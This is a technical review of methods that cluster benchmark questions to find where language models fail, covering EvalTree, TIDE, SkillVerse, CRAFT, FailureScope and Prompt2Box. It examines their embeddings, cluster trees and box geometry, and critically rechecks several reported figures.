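# Finding Systematic Weaknesses in Language Models by Clustering Evaluation Questions, and Comparing the Results Across Models

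## What an average score hides, and how clustering recovers it

Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. They usually report the average score over all the questions. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, by the skill each one requires. GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 75.1% on problems about counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on problems that use trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships. The average doesn't show this weakness, which would matter to someone who wanted a trigonometry tutor.

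Several methods now search for such groups automatically. They place the questions in a space where similar ones lie close together, group neighboring questions, and identify the groups where the model does badly. The aim is to list the model's weak areas without anyone having to guess them in advance.

The arithmetic of averages explains why the list is worth having. Suppose a benchmark of N questions splits into groups, where group k holds n_k questions and the model's average score on it is A_k. The overall score is then

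A = Σ (n_k / N) · A_k

Many different sets of group scores give the same average score, and a small group of questions has little effect on it. If a model's score on 2% of the questions drops from 80% to 30%, its overall score drops by only one point. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same one-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. Yet Opus led by 100% to 83.3% on reasoning about microeconomic markets, and GPT-5.4 led by 88.9% to 77.8% on contract law.

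Those contrasts call for some care, because a group of only eighteen questions could produce these exact percentages, and in a group that small one answer changes the score by more than five points. Chen and colleagues also chose them as striking examples from many groups. But larger groups show the same pattern. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared three leading models of that year whose overall accuracies were within 0.4% of each other, looking only at skills with at least 100 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of MATH in which the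 overall score was 54% but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%.

### The pipeline in five steps

The methods differ in almost every detail, but most follow the same general steps to turn a table of scores into a sentence describing a weakness.

1. Score every question. A question here is a single benchmark item or user prompt. Its score may be 0 or 1 for a wrong or right answer, or a grade from a judge (often another language model) where no single answer is correct.
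2. Embed the questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Since the numbers work as coordinates, each question becomes a point in a space. Some methods embed something other than the question itself. Zeng and colleagues, for example, embed a short description of the skill it requires.
3. Group the points. A clustering algorithm gathers points that lie close together, and each resulting group is a cluster. Many methods nest the clusters, so that a trigonometry cluster sits inside a geometry cluster, which sits inside the whole benchmark. The result is a cluster tree, with single questions at the bottom and all of them at the top. Each cluster in the tree is a node.
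4. Average the scores in each cluster and flag the low ones. A cluster counts as weak if it passes two tests. It must hold enough questions, which is the size threshold, and its average must be low enough. "Low enough" can mean at or below a fixed score cut-off, or significantly below one in a statistical test.
5. Describe the flagged clusters. A language model reads the questions in a weak cluster, or the skill descriptions that go with them, and writes a phrase that covers them. "Analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles" is a phrase of this kind.

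*EvalTree* and similar methods do not use the scores until the fourth step. They cluster the questions by text alone, so a researcher can reuse the same tree for a second model and only needs to average the new scores. But because steps two and three ignore the scores, the clusters may not match a model's weaknesses. Two questions can end up in the same cluster because both mention triangles, even if one is trivial and every model gets the other wrong.

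A developer can collect training data to match the phrase that describes a weakness. Zeng and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Synthetic problems aimed at the weaknesses they had found raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as the same number of problems aimed at mathematics in general.

### Systematic weaknesses and scattered errors

Most of these methods assume that at least some of a model's errors cluster. For example, a model that scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions makes 200 errors. If the errors fall at random, a cluster of 100 questions will contain about 20 of them, and only rarely fewer than 12 or more than 28, so no cluster stands out as a weakness. If instead 60 of the errors fall in one cluster of 100, the model scores 40% there and about 84% on the other questions. The overall score is still 80%, but a user who sees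 the cluster scores can tell which kind of question the model is most likely to get wrong.

A group of questions shows a systematic weakness when the model scores low on it and the questions share something a person could recognize without looking at the scores. A low score alone is not enough, because anyone can produce a group with a score of zero by collecting the questions the model got wrong. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) set out both requirements for image classifiers. The classifier should underperform on the group, and the group should be coherent, meaning that its members correspond to a concept a person can understand. A classifier underperforms on a group when its expected performance is lower inside the group than outside it by more than a chosen margin, which was ten points of accuracy for the classifiers they trained themselves.

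In their opening example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to look for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The models therefore often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who had not yet been treated and for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. A model could have high overall accuracy despite these failures.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter idea of coherence, requiring the errors in a group to be "wrong for the same reason". To make this precise, it estimates how much the model's error on each test example would change if the model were retrained without a given training example. Two errors count as having the same cause if the same training examples influence them in the same way.

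Errors on the same topic can have different causes. A model may fail one trigonometry problem because it misreads the diagram and the next because it makes an algebra mistake, and these errors might need different remedies. Clustering by the text of the questions aims to group them by topic. This gives a developer a place to look, but finding the cause takes further work.

### Why ready-made subject labels are not enough

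Many benchmarks label their questions by subject, which makes it easy to average the scores for each subject. But the labels are too coarse to rely on, and some benchmarks have none.

Category labels are often too broad. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that scores badly on "algebra" overall but does well on the four basic operations and badly on abstract algebra. Reporting algebra as the weakness would lead a developer to collect the wrong data. Labels can also be too narrow. A benchmark with hundreds of tiny categories has only a few questions in each, so the averages are noisy, and a reader has to infer any general pattern from a long list of small categories. The right level of detail also depends on the model, since one model may fail at all of algebra and another at only one part of it. Chen and colleagues make this objection to labels in general, because labels fix the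 level of detail before anyone has seen where a given model fails.

Moayeri and colleagues also point out that labeling questions by hand costs more as the questions become more numerous and difficult, and that benchmarks use different labels. These differences make it hard to combine questions across benchmarks, even though a skill that is rare in one benchmark can have plenty of questions across a dozen. When the team drew questions from 12 benchmarks together instead of one at a time, they obtained 51% more groups of usable size.

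Some collections of questions have no labels at all. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one, collects real user requests, which test abilities that nobody listed beforehand. Even when labels exist, they may omit the feature that the failures share. In the X-ray example, that feature was the absence of a chest drain, which a hospital has little reason to record in its metadata.

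### From image classifiers to cluster trees

The approach developed under the name slice discovery, in research on image classifiers and other models with unstructured inputs. A slice is a group of examples that share an attribute. Before *Domino*, several methods already embedded the inputs and looked for regions where the model performed poorly, but nobody had compared them on a large scale. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak slice. Existing methods succeeded in at most 23% of them. *Domino* succeeded in 36%, a clear advance, but still missed nearly two thirds of the known weaknesses. It embeds images and text in the same space, so nearby text can describe a slice.

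Wang and colleagues later added a variant that repeatedly splits the data into a tree of slices, stopping at any slice with more than a chosen number of examples and less than a chosen accuracy. These two settings are the same as the size threshold and the score cut-off.

Researchers studying language models began with flat lists of skills. *QualEval* (Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to read samples of a dataset and propose domains and sub-tasks. An optimization procedure then assigns every question to two domains and two sub-tasks. Practitioners who checked 100 questions judged the domains correct 84% of the time and the sub-tasks 90%. Moayeri and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of 46,000 questions and name the skill behind every step. GPT-4o named skills at several levels of detail, but the resulting groups did not form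 a tree.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) organized clusters into a tree in a form that later work on weaknesses took up. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its assistant Claude. The system extracts attributes such as the topic from each conversation, embeds and clusters them, has a model title each cluster, and arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. It maps usage and does not grade answers, so it does not identify weak clusters. A few months later, Zeng and colleagues added scores to such a tree. They acknowledge that others had already proposed clustering a dataset recursively, and see their own contribution partly in comparing how well the weaknesses found by different methods hold up. In *SkillVerse*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model criticize each answer, then clustered the criticisms from the bottom up into a tree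 that can be cut at whatever level of detail a reader wants.

The newest papers disagree about what makes questions similar. Chen and colleagues argue that trees based on similarity of meaning ignore the best evidence available, which is how models actually behaved. Their method has a language model propose ways to split the questions, then uses the evaluated models' scores to choose which split to keep. *FailureScope* (2026) also groups by behavior, using the results of 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. *Prompt2Box* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) still relies on the text but changes the embedding to reflect how demanding a prompt is as well as its topic.

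### One count, two uses

Bhuiya and colleagues count the clusters flagged as weak for 17 models and use the count for two purposes.

In the main text, a higher count of weak clusters indicates a better clustering method, on the reasoning that a poor method dilutes weaknesses by mixing unrelated questions. Suppose a model averages 30% on ten trigonometry problems and 90% on ten counting problems, and a cluster is weak if its average is below 50%. A method that separates the two groups finds one weak cluster, while a method that combines them gets an average of 60% and finds none. By this standard, the new embedding is better than a conventional one. It yields 7.7% more weak clusters of two or more prompts, and about 13.5% more when the counts are summed over all size thresholds.

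In the appendix, Bhuiya and colleagues plot the same count separately for each model. A higher count would indicate that a model fails in more areas only if the clustering stayed the same while the model changed, which is the reverse of the first use. But each of the 17 models has its own tree of 500 prompts, so a higher count may come from the model or from the way its tree happened to divide the prompts. The 13.5% gain is in what the method detects on the same models. Only the embedding changed, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the models had become weaker.

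## What gets embedded: question text, required skill, critique or pass/fail record

The choice of what to embed limits which weaknesses a method can find, regardless of the later steps. A weakness can appear as a cluster only if the questions that share it are close together in the embedding, and two questions that are close together under one representation may be far apart under another.

An example from Tian and colleagues' *SkillVerse* shows the difference. A user asks for a ten-day itinerary for a family trip to two to five cities in Eastern Europe, with a paragraph on each city in a tone that will appeal to teenagers, and then for the city names alone in JSON. Of the two models that answered, one included Germany, which is usually counted as Central Europe. The other suggested visiting five countries and wrote too formally.

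### The question's own words

The simplest choice is to embed the text of the prompt. The itinerary request would probably land near other travel requests, and a model that does badly on travel would have a weak cluster there. But the two models had more specific problems than travel. One made a mistake in geography, and the other misjudged the pace and tone. A model could also get the tone wrong when explaining photosynthesis to teenagers, but that request would land in a different cluster because its text is about biology.

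Embedding the question text takes little compute, and a researcher can do it before any model has answered a question. But the similarity between embeddings depends mostly on subject and wording, which may have little to do with what makes a question hard.

### The skill a question requires

Zeng and colleagues embed a description of the skill needed to answer each question instead of the question itself. GPT-4o mini reads the question and a reference solution, then writes one phrase naming the skill. The researchers instruct it to make the phrase detailed but leave out the particulars of the question. They add "The model has the following skill or capability:" before each phrase and embed the resulting sentence with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model.

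Removing the particulars changes which questions count as similar. A word problem about two trains and another about mixing paint share almost no vocabulary, but if both can be solved with a pair of linear equations, their skill phrases should have similar embeddings. The skill phrase for the itinerary might be "planning a multi-stop trip to suit a given audience and format", which would move the prompt away from essays about Prague and toward requests to organize an event.

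The quality of the skill phrase depends on the reference solution. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, supplies final answers without working, so Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's responses as the reference, and they warn that these may contain errors. Open-ended user requests have no single correct solution, so the phrase describes the skill used in one model's response. For Chatbot Arena, that was the response of the highest-ranked model that had answered the request.

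A more basic limit is that each question gets only one phrase. The itinerary question requires geography, planning, appropriate tone and correct JSON, and a single phrase must either blend these skills or omit some. If a model often gets JSON wrong, its failures will be scattered across travel, cooking, finance and every other topic where users ask for JSON. The model's score will drop by a few points in each of those clusters, and none will stand out.

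### Critiques and grading criteria

Tian and colleagues avoid this by embedding pieces of a critique of the answer. They first use programs to check features such as word counts and output formats, which language models judge unreliably. A language model, usually Gemini 1.5 Pro, then receives the results and writes a critique. They then break the critique into "atomic judgments", each of which names a model, states whether it succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, and names one task. For the itinerary, these include that model A failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe and that model B failed to write in an engaging tone.

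The embedding includes only the task. Successes and failures at writing in an engaging tone therefore fall in the same cluster, and the cluster's score is the share of successes. If the embedding included the verdict, failures might cluster with other failures, and the scores would mean little.

This representation can find weaknesses that cut across topics. The clusters that Tian and colleagues report include producing JSON, ending a response with a specified phrase and keeping to a word count. On all three, they found that larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Requests on any subject can include these demands, so clustering by topic would spread them across different clusters.

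Embedding critiques makes the results depend on the critic, because a failure that the critic overlooks is never embedded. When Tian and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat the critiques for 1,000 pairs of responses, its judgments correlated with Gemini's at only 0.65. They also asked people to rate how similar pairs of tasks were, and these ratings correlated with the embedding similarity at 0.643. Agreement was better for the coarser decision that clustering requires. Excluding pairs that people found ambiguous, the clusters matched human judgment on roughly nine pairs in ten. Because the critiques depend on what each model wrote, two models may get different clusters.

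A rubric, a list of criteria written before grading, removes some of this dependence. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) turns every pair of a prompt and a criterion into a separate point. The criteria for the itinerary might be that all the cities are in Eastern Europe, the tone suits teenagers and the last part is valid JSON. For each criterion, a language model writes a short description of the skill it tests, without the context of the prompt. The embedding model is again text-embedding-3-small, so the main change from Zeng and colleagues' representation is that each prompt has several points, each with its own pass or fail.

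The approach needs detailed rubrics. Gupta and colleagues had them for 1,161 prompts in finance and law, which produced 20,443 points, or almost 18 per prompt. These points are not independent, since one bad answer can fail many criteria. A cluster of 30 criteria is therefore weaker evidence than a cluster of 30 separate questions, because it may come from far fewer than 30 answers.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the finer unit leads to better training data. They fine-tuned four small open models on synthetic examples aimed at the weaknesses they had found, then compared the results with fine-tuning on examples aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found and on untargeted examples. *CRAFT* had the best average in seven of eight combinations of model and field. It led EvalTree by more than five points in two of the finance comparisons and by less than three in the other five. EvalTree led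 by 0.6 points in the eighth.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, because the two methods also build their trees differently. Later choices can also have a large effect. For Llama 3.1 8B on the legal benchmarks, changing only how CRAFT picked weak clusters from its tree moved the average by at least 6.7 points, more than twice its lead over EvalTree there. The reported margins of error also leave out variation between training runs, because they come from repeatedly sampling answers from the same trained models.

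### Concepts inside the model

Bohacek and colleagues represent a text by the activations it produces inside a language model. They pass these through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts them into a very long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each position in the list corresponds to one concept that a person would recognize. A language model has written a label for each position. The itinerary might activate concepts for travel planning, place names and structured data, each to a different degree.

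This method has no clusters in the strict sense. For each question *i* and concept *c*, the researchers add up the concept's activation over the text and divide by the length, which gives a weight a_ci. If m_i is the model's score on the question, between 0 and 1, its score on the concept within one benchmark is

χ_c = Σ m_i · a_ci / Σ a_ci

Suppose three questions activate a concept with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model fails the first and passes the other two. Its score on the concept is 0.4, although it passed two thirds of the questions. Each question counts toward every concept it activates, so the itinerary question no longer has to belong to one group.

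The first version of the study covered two small open models and ten benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored especially low on concepts such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests, cooking times in recipes and code that checks for palindromes. Bohacek and colleagues extended the study to five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks for the ICML 2026 version.

The list of concepts exists before anyone chooses a benchmark, so it can also show what a benchmark lacks. Across the ten original benchmarks, 314 concepts had no meaningful activation, including one for an assistant explaining why it needs more information. Clustering a benchmark's questions cannot find a topic that the benchmark omits.

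A low score is harder to interpret. One of Llama's weak concepts was labeled "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision", although the model handles only text. Bohacek and colleagues traced the activations to image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. Another weak concept was the addition operator. This doesn't show that the model cannot add, because plus signs appear in difficult algebra as well as in simple sums, and a failed question counts against every active concept, including those unrelated to the failure.

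The scores are fairly stable. Across 100 repetitions that each dropped a random fifth of the questions, Llama's concept scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. This suggests that sampling noise is small, but it is little evidence that the labels are right. The method also cannot detect any concept that the autoencoder failed to learn.

### Which models fail the question

*FailureScope* relies least on the question's text. It represents a question mainly by its pass/fail record, meaning which of 18 models got it right. For the itinerary prompt, a judge would grade 18 answers, and each grade of 0.7 or more would be counted as a pass. The prompt would then be represented as a row of 18 ones and zeros, and its neighbors would be questions with similar rows, whatever their subject.

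The study kept only the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed. Each question has two vectors, one from an embedding of its text and one from its pass/fail record. *FailureScope* scales both to length 1 and joins them end to end:

z = [α · meaning, (1 − α) · pass/fail]

The weight α runs from 0, which uses only the record, to 1, which uses only the text. At the chosen value of 0.1, a difference in the record counts 81 times as much as an equal difference in meaning, because squared distances multiply each part by the square of its weight, which is 0.81 for the record and 0.01 for meaning. The text therefore matters mostly between questions with nearly identical records.

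After compressing the joined vectors to 30 dimensions, *FailureScope* clusters them with an algorithm that can leave outlying questions unassigned. It reports these results for six values of α:

| α | Clusters | Questions unassigned | Clusters spanning benchmarks | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (record only) | 16 | 20.3% | 81.2% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 25 | 3.0% | 86.7% | 0.119 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 23.7% | 78.6% | 0.28 |
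| 0.5 | 12 | 26.2% | 66.7% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 16.4% | 25.0% | 0.08 |
| 1 (meaning only) | 15 | 45.2% | 40.0% | 0.09 |

Clustering by meaning alone does badly on these figures, because it leaves almost half of the questions without a cluster and most of its clusters contain questions from only one benchmark. At α = 0.1, nearly every question has a cluster, and most clusters contain questions from several benchmarks.

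The case for α = 0.1 in particular is weaker. *FailureScope* states that silhouette guided the choice. A question's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all questions is near 1 when clusters are tight and well separated. That average was 0.28 at α = 0.3 and only 0.119 at α = 0.1, so 0.3 was the better choice by this measure. The low share of unassigned questions is a better argument for 0.1.

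Even that row may not be comparable with the others. An appendix reports nine clusters and a silhouette of 0.082 at the chosen settings, before a second step subdivides large clusters. It is unclear from the paper whether the other rows include this step. The 86.7% also cannot be a share of 25 clusters. It matches 13 out of 15, and an earlier version of the clustering had 15 clusters, so the figure may be left over from that version.

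### Gaps and errors in the pass/fail record

Missing data is a more serious problem. For twelve of the 18 models, the results came from a public leaderboard that covered only three of the study's six benchmarks, and 55.2% of the entries in the pass/fail table were missing. *FailureScope* fills each gap with the model's average, so questions can end up close together because they are missing the same data. For example, any two coding questions share the same twelve filled-in numbers, and if the other six models fail both, their records are identical.

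Filling the gaps with zeros instead of averages raises the silhouette from 0.119 to 0.774 and reduces the number of clusters from 25 to 10. Leaving the gaps unfilled gives a silhouette of 0.562, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that filling them improves the clustering. The high silhouettes don't prove that the clusters are better, since a shared pattern of gaps can produce tight groups by itself.

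*FailureScope* tests whether its silhouette could arise by chance. It shuffles each model's results across the questions 1,000 times while keeping the cluster labels fixed, and no shuffle matches the real silhouette. But shuffling breaks up the pattern of missing data as well as the pattern of shared failures. The labels were also fitted to the real data and never refitted to the shuffled data. The test therefore rules out a chance arrangement of the results but doesn't show that shared failures explain the silhouette.

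Some of the failures look doubtful. *FailureScope* classes 836 of its 1,253 questions as universal failures, and 809 of these come from two benchmarks, MMLU and a set of short Python problems called MBPP. Its breakdown implies that GPT-5.4 failed at least 356 of the 500 MMLU questions, which would put its accuracy below 29%. Chen and colleagues measured 88.73% for the same model on their own MMLU sample. *FailureScope* also reports that GPT-5.4 failed 96% of a group of business governance questions, while Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed 52%. A grading fault seems much more likely than a real weakness. If so, it may help explain why MMLU questions ended up in clusters with Python problems, which the paper presents as a discovery about shared failures.

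Clustering questions by their pass/fail records will group badly graded questions as readily as hard ones. A cluster of badly graded questions can be useful for checking a benchmark, but a developer who collected training data for it would waste the effort.

### Easy names or shared failures

A topic cluster is easy to name, but it can mix trivial questions with very hard ones. *Prompt2Box* addresses this from the text side with box embeddings that also reflect how demanding a prompt is. A pass/fail cluster groups questions with similar results, but they may have nothing else in common. In a check on the earlier 15-cluster version of *FailureScope*, a second language model judged that only 54.7% of sampled questions fitted their cluster's label. The figure was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters and 30.0% for the pieces of the largest cluster. Many of these groups would not qualify as systematic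 weaknesses by the standard of coherence that *Domino* set for image classifiers, although clusters built from 17 models helped predict where an eighteenth would fail.

Pass/fail clustering also needs many models. With one model, it only separates the questions answered correctly from those answered incorrectly. Five models allow only 32 different pass/fail records. In a second study, *FailureScope* used five models' records to cluster 363 tasks set in conversations of varying length, without using the text. The largest cluster held 162 tasks that every model failed. They involved many different skills, but most came from the longest conversations. Clustering by topic would probably have missed that common factor, but with pass/fail clustering a person could find it only by examining the cluster afterward.

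*TIDE* offers a way to form groups that have names and also reflect a model's failures. A language model proposes ways to divide the questions, and the method uses evaluation scores to choose among them. The language model describes each division in words and sees only the questions and reference answers, never a model's output. To test how much the scores contribute, Chen and colleagues kept the proposals but chose among them at random. The weak groups then fell only 1.53 points below the model's overall accuracy, compared with 13.59 when the choice was based on scores. The ranking of weak groups was about as stable on held-out questions either way, at 0.93 and 0.94. Sensible descriptions were therefore enough to produce stable groups, but finding groups that were actually weak required the scores.

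Chen and colleagues also argue that their rule separates a weakness of one model from questions that are hard for all of them. The rule favors divisions that make each model's results more consistent within a group and that widen the differences between models. Once every model fails everything in a group, dividing it further gains nothing, so the tree stops there. The rule can still create such a group, however. If every model fails one half of a set and passes the other, separating the halves reduces the variance of each model's scores within a group from 0.25 to zero, so the rule favors doing it. To tell whether the hard half is a weakness of one model, a researcher still has to check how the others did on it.

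## Telling a weak topic from a demanding prompt

Two prompts can share a topic but differ greatly in how much they ask for. Bhuiya and colleagues illustrate the problem with four requests for fiction:

- A asks for a story of about 500 words about a romantic adventure of a robot and a person.
- B asks for a short story about a robot's adventure.
- C asks for a short adventure story.
- D asks for a romantic story.

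In a conventional embedding, A is close to D because both are about romance. Suppose a model scores 9 out of 10 on D and 3 on A. If a clustering algorithm pairs them, their average is 6, and a developer using a cut-off of 6 would conclude that the model is bad at romantic stories. But the model can write a romantic story, since it scored 9 on D. If it also does badly on B, its weakness is more likely to be robot adventures, and a method that paired A with B would find that.

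Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't record that A is a special case of D. Research on scientific papers shows a similar limit. In *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), text embeddings matched papers to others from the same subfield 45–52% of the time, but only 15–21% of a paper's ten nearest neighbors shared its research agenda. Some drop is inevitable because an agenda covers fewer papers than a subfield. Still, four independently trained embedding models all scored in that low range.

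### Prompts as boxes

The specificity of a prompt is the number of constraints, stated or implied, that it places on a valid answer. Adding a constraint can rule out answers that were valid before, but it can't make new ones valid. One prompt entails another if every valid answer to the first is also a valid answer to the second. For example, a prompt for a romantic story with a robot in it entails a prompt for a romantic story, but the reverse is not true because most romantic stories have no robot in them.

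*Prompt2Box* therefore represents each prompt as a box instead of a point. The box stands for the set of valid answers, so a general prompt should have a large box and a more specific version of it should have a smaller box inside. In each dimension *d*, an encoder gives prompt *a* a center c_d and a half-width w_d, and the box runs from c_d − w_d to c_d + w_d. Its volume is the product of its side lengths:

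Vol(a) = Π 2w_d

Two boxes overlap in a dimension from the higher of their lower edges to the lower of their upper edges. The product of these overlaps is the volume of the intersection, Vol(a∩b), which is zero if the boxes miss each other in even one dimension. Bhuiya and colleagues use this volume as the similarity of two prompts. For entailment they use the share of *a*'s box that lies inside *b*'s:

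p(b|a) = Vol(a∩b) / Vol(a)

The score is 1 when *a* lies entirely inside *b*. It uses the notation of conditional probability. *Probabilistic Box Embeddings for Uncertain Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2021) gives the example that the probability that something is a mammal, given that it is a cat, is the share of the cat box that lies inside the mammal box.

Here is an invented example in two dimensions, where volume is just area:

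| Prompt | Center | Half-widths | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: romantic story | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 60 |
| B: robot adventure | (9, 4.5) | (3, 2.5) | 6 to 12 | 2 to 7 | 30 |
| A: romantic robot adventure | (9, 3.5) | (2, 1.5) | 7 to 11 | 2 to 5 | 12 |

A and D overlap from 7 to 10 horizontally and from 2 to 5 vertically, an area of 9. So p(D|A) = 9/12 = 0.75 and p(A|D) = 9/60 = 0.15. A distance between points is the same in both directions, but these probabilities differ, and the higher p(D|A) shows that A is the more specific prompt. A perfect encoder would give p(D|A) = 1, but trained boxes only approximate containment. A lies entirely inside B, so their intersection has an area of 12 and p(B|A) = 1. A is therefore closer to B than to D, and a clustering rule that merges boxes when enclosing both adds little volume would join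 A to B first.

The real boxes have 768 dimensions, so shortening every side by 1% divides the volume by more than 2,000. Because volume is so sensitive to width, it is easier to work with its logarithm.

### Teaching an encoder to nest its boxes

The encoder starts from MPNet, an existing text embedding model. Two small networks on top of it produce the center and the widths, and add about 2% more parameters.

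Boxes with hard edges are difficult to train. If two boxes that should overlap are far apart, the volume of their intersection stays zero after a small move, so it doesn't indicate which way to move them. *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Boratko and colleagues, 2020) replaces each edge with a random variable and uses the expected volume of the intersection, which depends on every edge. *Prompt2Box* uses a smooth approximation to this expected volume. *Box Embeddings* (2021) shows the effect on two separate boxes, X and Y, where reducing the training loss, −log(Vol(X∩Y)/Vol(Y)), pulls Y inside X.

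The encoder also needs examples of which prompts should overlap and which should nest. Bhuiya and colleagues trained it on 203,138 examples, about 50,000 from each of four sources plus a small linking set:

- Infinity Instruct supplies prompts with their responses. The box of a prompt should overlap the box of its own response more than those of other responses. This teaches similarity.
- MultiNLI supplies pairs of ordinary sentences with labels for whether the first entails the second.
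- WildChat supplies real user requests. GPT-4.1 rewrote each one in steadily more general forms, producing 20,000 chains of four to ten levels. The researchers gave it an example to follow, in which the most general form of a request for a C++ program that checks whether a country borders the Mediterranean is a request for code that performs a task.
- Suri supplies writing goals with about ten constraints each. Combining a goal with different subsets of its constraints gives prompts that are closely related although neither entails the other, such as a romantic story set in Paris and a romantic story told in letters.

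GPT-4.1 was instructed to keep its rewrites about the same length as the originals or slightly shorter. Otherwise, the encoder could learn to give long prompts small boxes without learning anything about constraints.

After training on the four sources, the encoder was good at entailment but noticeably worse at similarity. Most of the similarity examples came from one dataset and the chains from another, so Bhuiya and colleagues suspected that the encoder had learned the two tasks in separate parts of the space. They built the linking set to connect those parts. For a prompt from Infinity Instruct, they retrieved similar WildChat requests, and GPT-4.1 picked the most specific rewrite that was still more general than the prompt. These 3,138 links make up only about 1.5% of the training data but have a large effect on the results.

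### Boxes against vectors

The conventional baseline also starts from MPNet and trains on the same examples. One vector cannot contain another, so the baseline treats every entailment pair as a pair of similar texts. The table compares the two methods and three variants. "No entailment" means training on Infinity Instruct alone.

| Version | Finding a more specific prompt | Ordinary similarity | Error in predicting scores |
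|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 0.640 | 0.835 | 1.606 |
| Vector, no entailment | 0.627 | 0.704 | 1.561 |
| Box | 0.738 | 0.760 | 1.549 |
| Box, no entailment | 0.687 | 0.727 | 1.528 |
| Box, no linking set | 0.775 | 0.661 | 1.478 |

The first column uses FollowBench, which contains the same request at several levels, each with more constraints than the last. Given one of 688 prompts, the method has to retrieve a version of the same request with more constraints. Boxes succeed 73.8% of the time and vectors 64.0%. Both the geometry and the data seem to help. Without entailment data, boxes still lead by six points. Adding the data raises the success rate of boxes by five points but that of vectors by only one, presumably because vectors can't store the direction of the relation.

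Boxes are worse than vectors at measuring ordinary similarity. The second column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, which is 0.760 for the box model and 0.835 for the vector model. Without the linking set, the box model's correlation would be 0.661. A developer who uses boxes to separate prompts by specificity therefore gets somewhat worse grouping by topic.

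The last column shows how well the scores on nearby prompts predict each other, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded responses from 17 models. For each model, Bhuiya and colleagues set aside 30% of the prompts and predicted the score on each from the average score of its five nearest neighbors in the other 70%. The column gives the root mean squared error, so lower is better. Using five random prompts instead of the nearest ones gives an error of 1.829.

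The paper reports an average of 1.528 for the box model, but its figures for the 17 models average 1.549. The 1.528 is the average for boxes trained without entailment data, which the paper reports as 1.561. The table above uses the corrected values. Boxes still beat the main vector baseline on all 17 models, but they reduce the error by 3.6% instead of 4.9%. The reduction is less than 1% compared with vectors trained without entailment data, which predict scores better than the main baseline.

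The correction also changes the test's result on specificity. Entailment data appears to improve prediction with the printed averages, but with the corrected ones the full box model does worse than boxes trained without that data, and this holds for 14 of the 17 models. The version with entailment data and no linking set has the lowest error. Learning entailment can therefore help with prediction, but the links that restore similarity more than cancel the gain. Bhuiya and colleagues use the linked version in their later experiments because it is better overall.

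This may be partly due to how the test finds neighbors. It ranks them by the volume of the intersection, so a small box is equally close to every box that contains it, however large. In the example above, A would be as close to a huge box for "write a story" as it is to B. Because the ranking doesn't favor neighbors of similar specificity, this is a weak test of whether specificity predicts scores.

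### Volume against prompt length

A simpler way to estimate specificity is to count words, since each constraint usually takes some words to state. Bhuiya and colleagues report 45% lower error with box volume than with word count.

The error measures how far a model's smoothed UltraFeedback scores fall from an S-shaped curve fitted to them. It does not compare box volume with known levels of specificity. For each of 16 models, the paper fitted one curve to the scores plotted against the logarithm of box volume and another to the scores plotted against the logarithm of prompt length. The 45% means that the scores follow such a curve more closely when prompts are ordered by volume than by length.

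This is useful evidence that volume reflects some aspect of difficulty that length doesn't. But a good fit is not enough by itself. Even a measure unrelated to the scores could fit well, because it would give a nearly flat line, which an S-shaped curve can match. The curve's steepness matters too, and Bhuiya and colleagues derive a second measure from where its steep middle part begins and ends. Volume's advantage was also smaller on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which a reward model scored. The average reduction in error there was 18%, and length did better than volume for three of the 16 models.

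Box volume does reflect the known difference between WildChat and WildBench, which is a selection of WildChat's harder and more specific requests. When Bhuiya and colleagues plotted 150 prompts from each dataset, the WildBench prompts had consistently smaller boxes, while a plot of the vectors did not clearly separate the datasets.

### How far people agree on specificity

None of this shows that box volume matches what a person would mean by "more specific". To check, Bhuiya and colleagues gave four people 50 pairs of prompts and asked which prompt in each pair was more specific, or whether the two were equal. They were mainly testing GPT-5.1-mini, which they had used to judge many more pairs in the same way.

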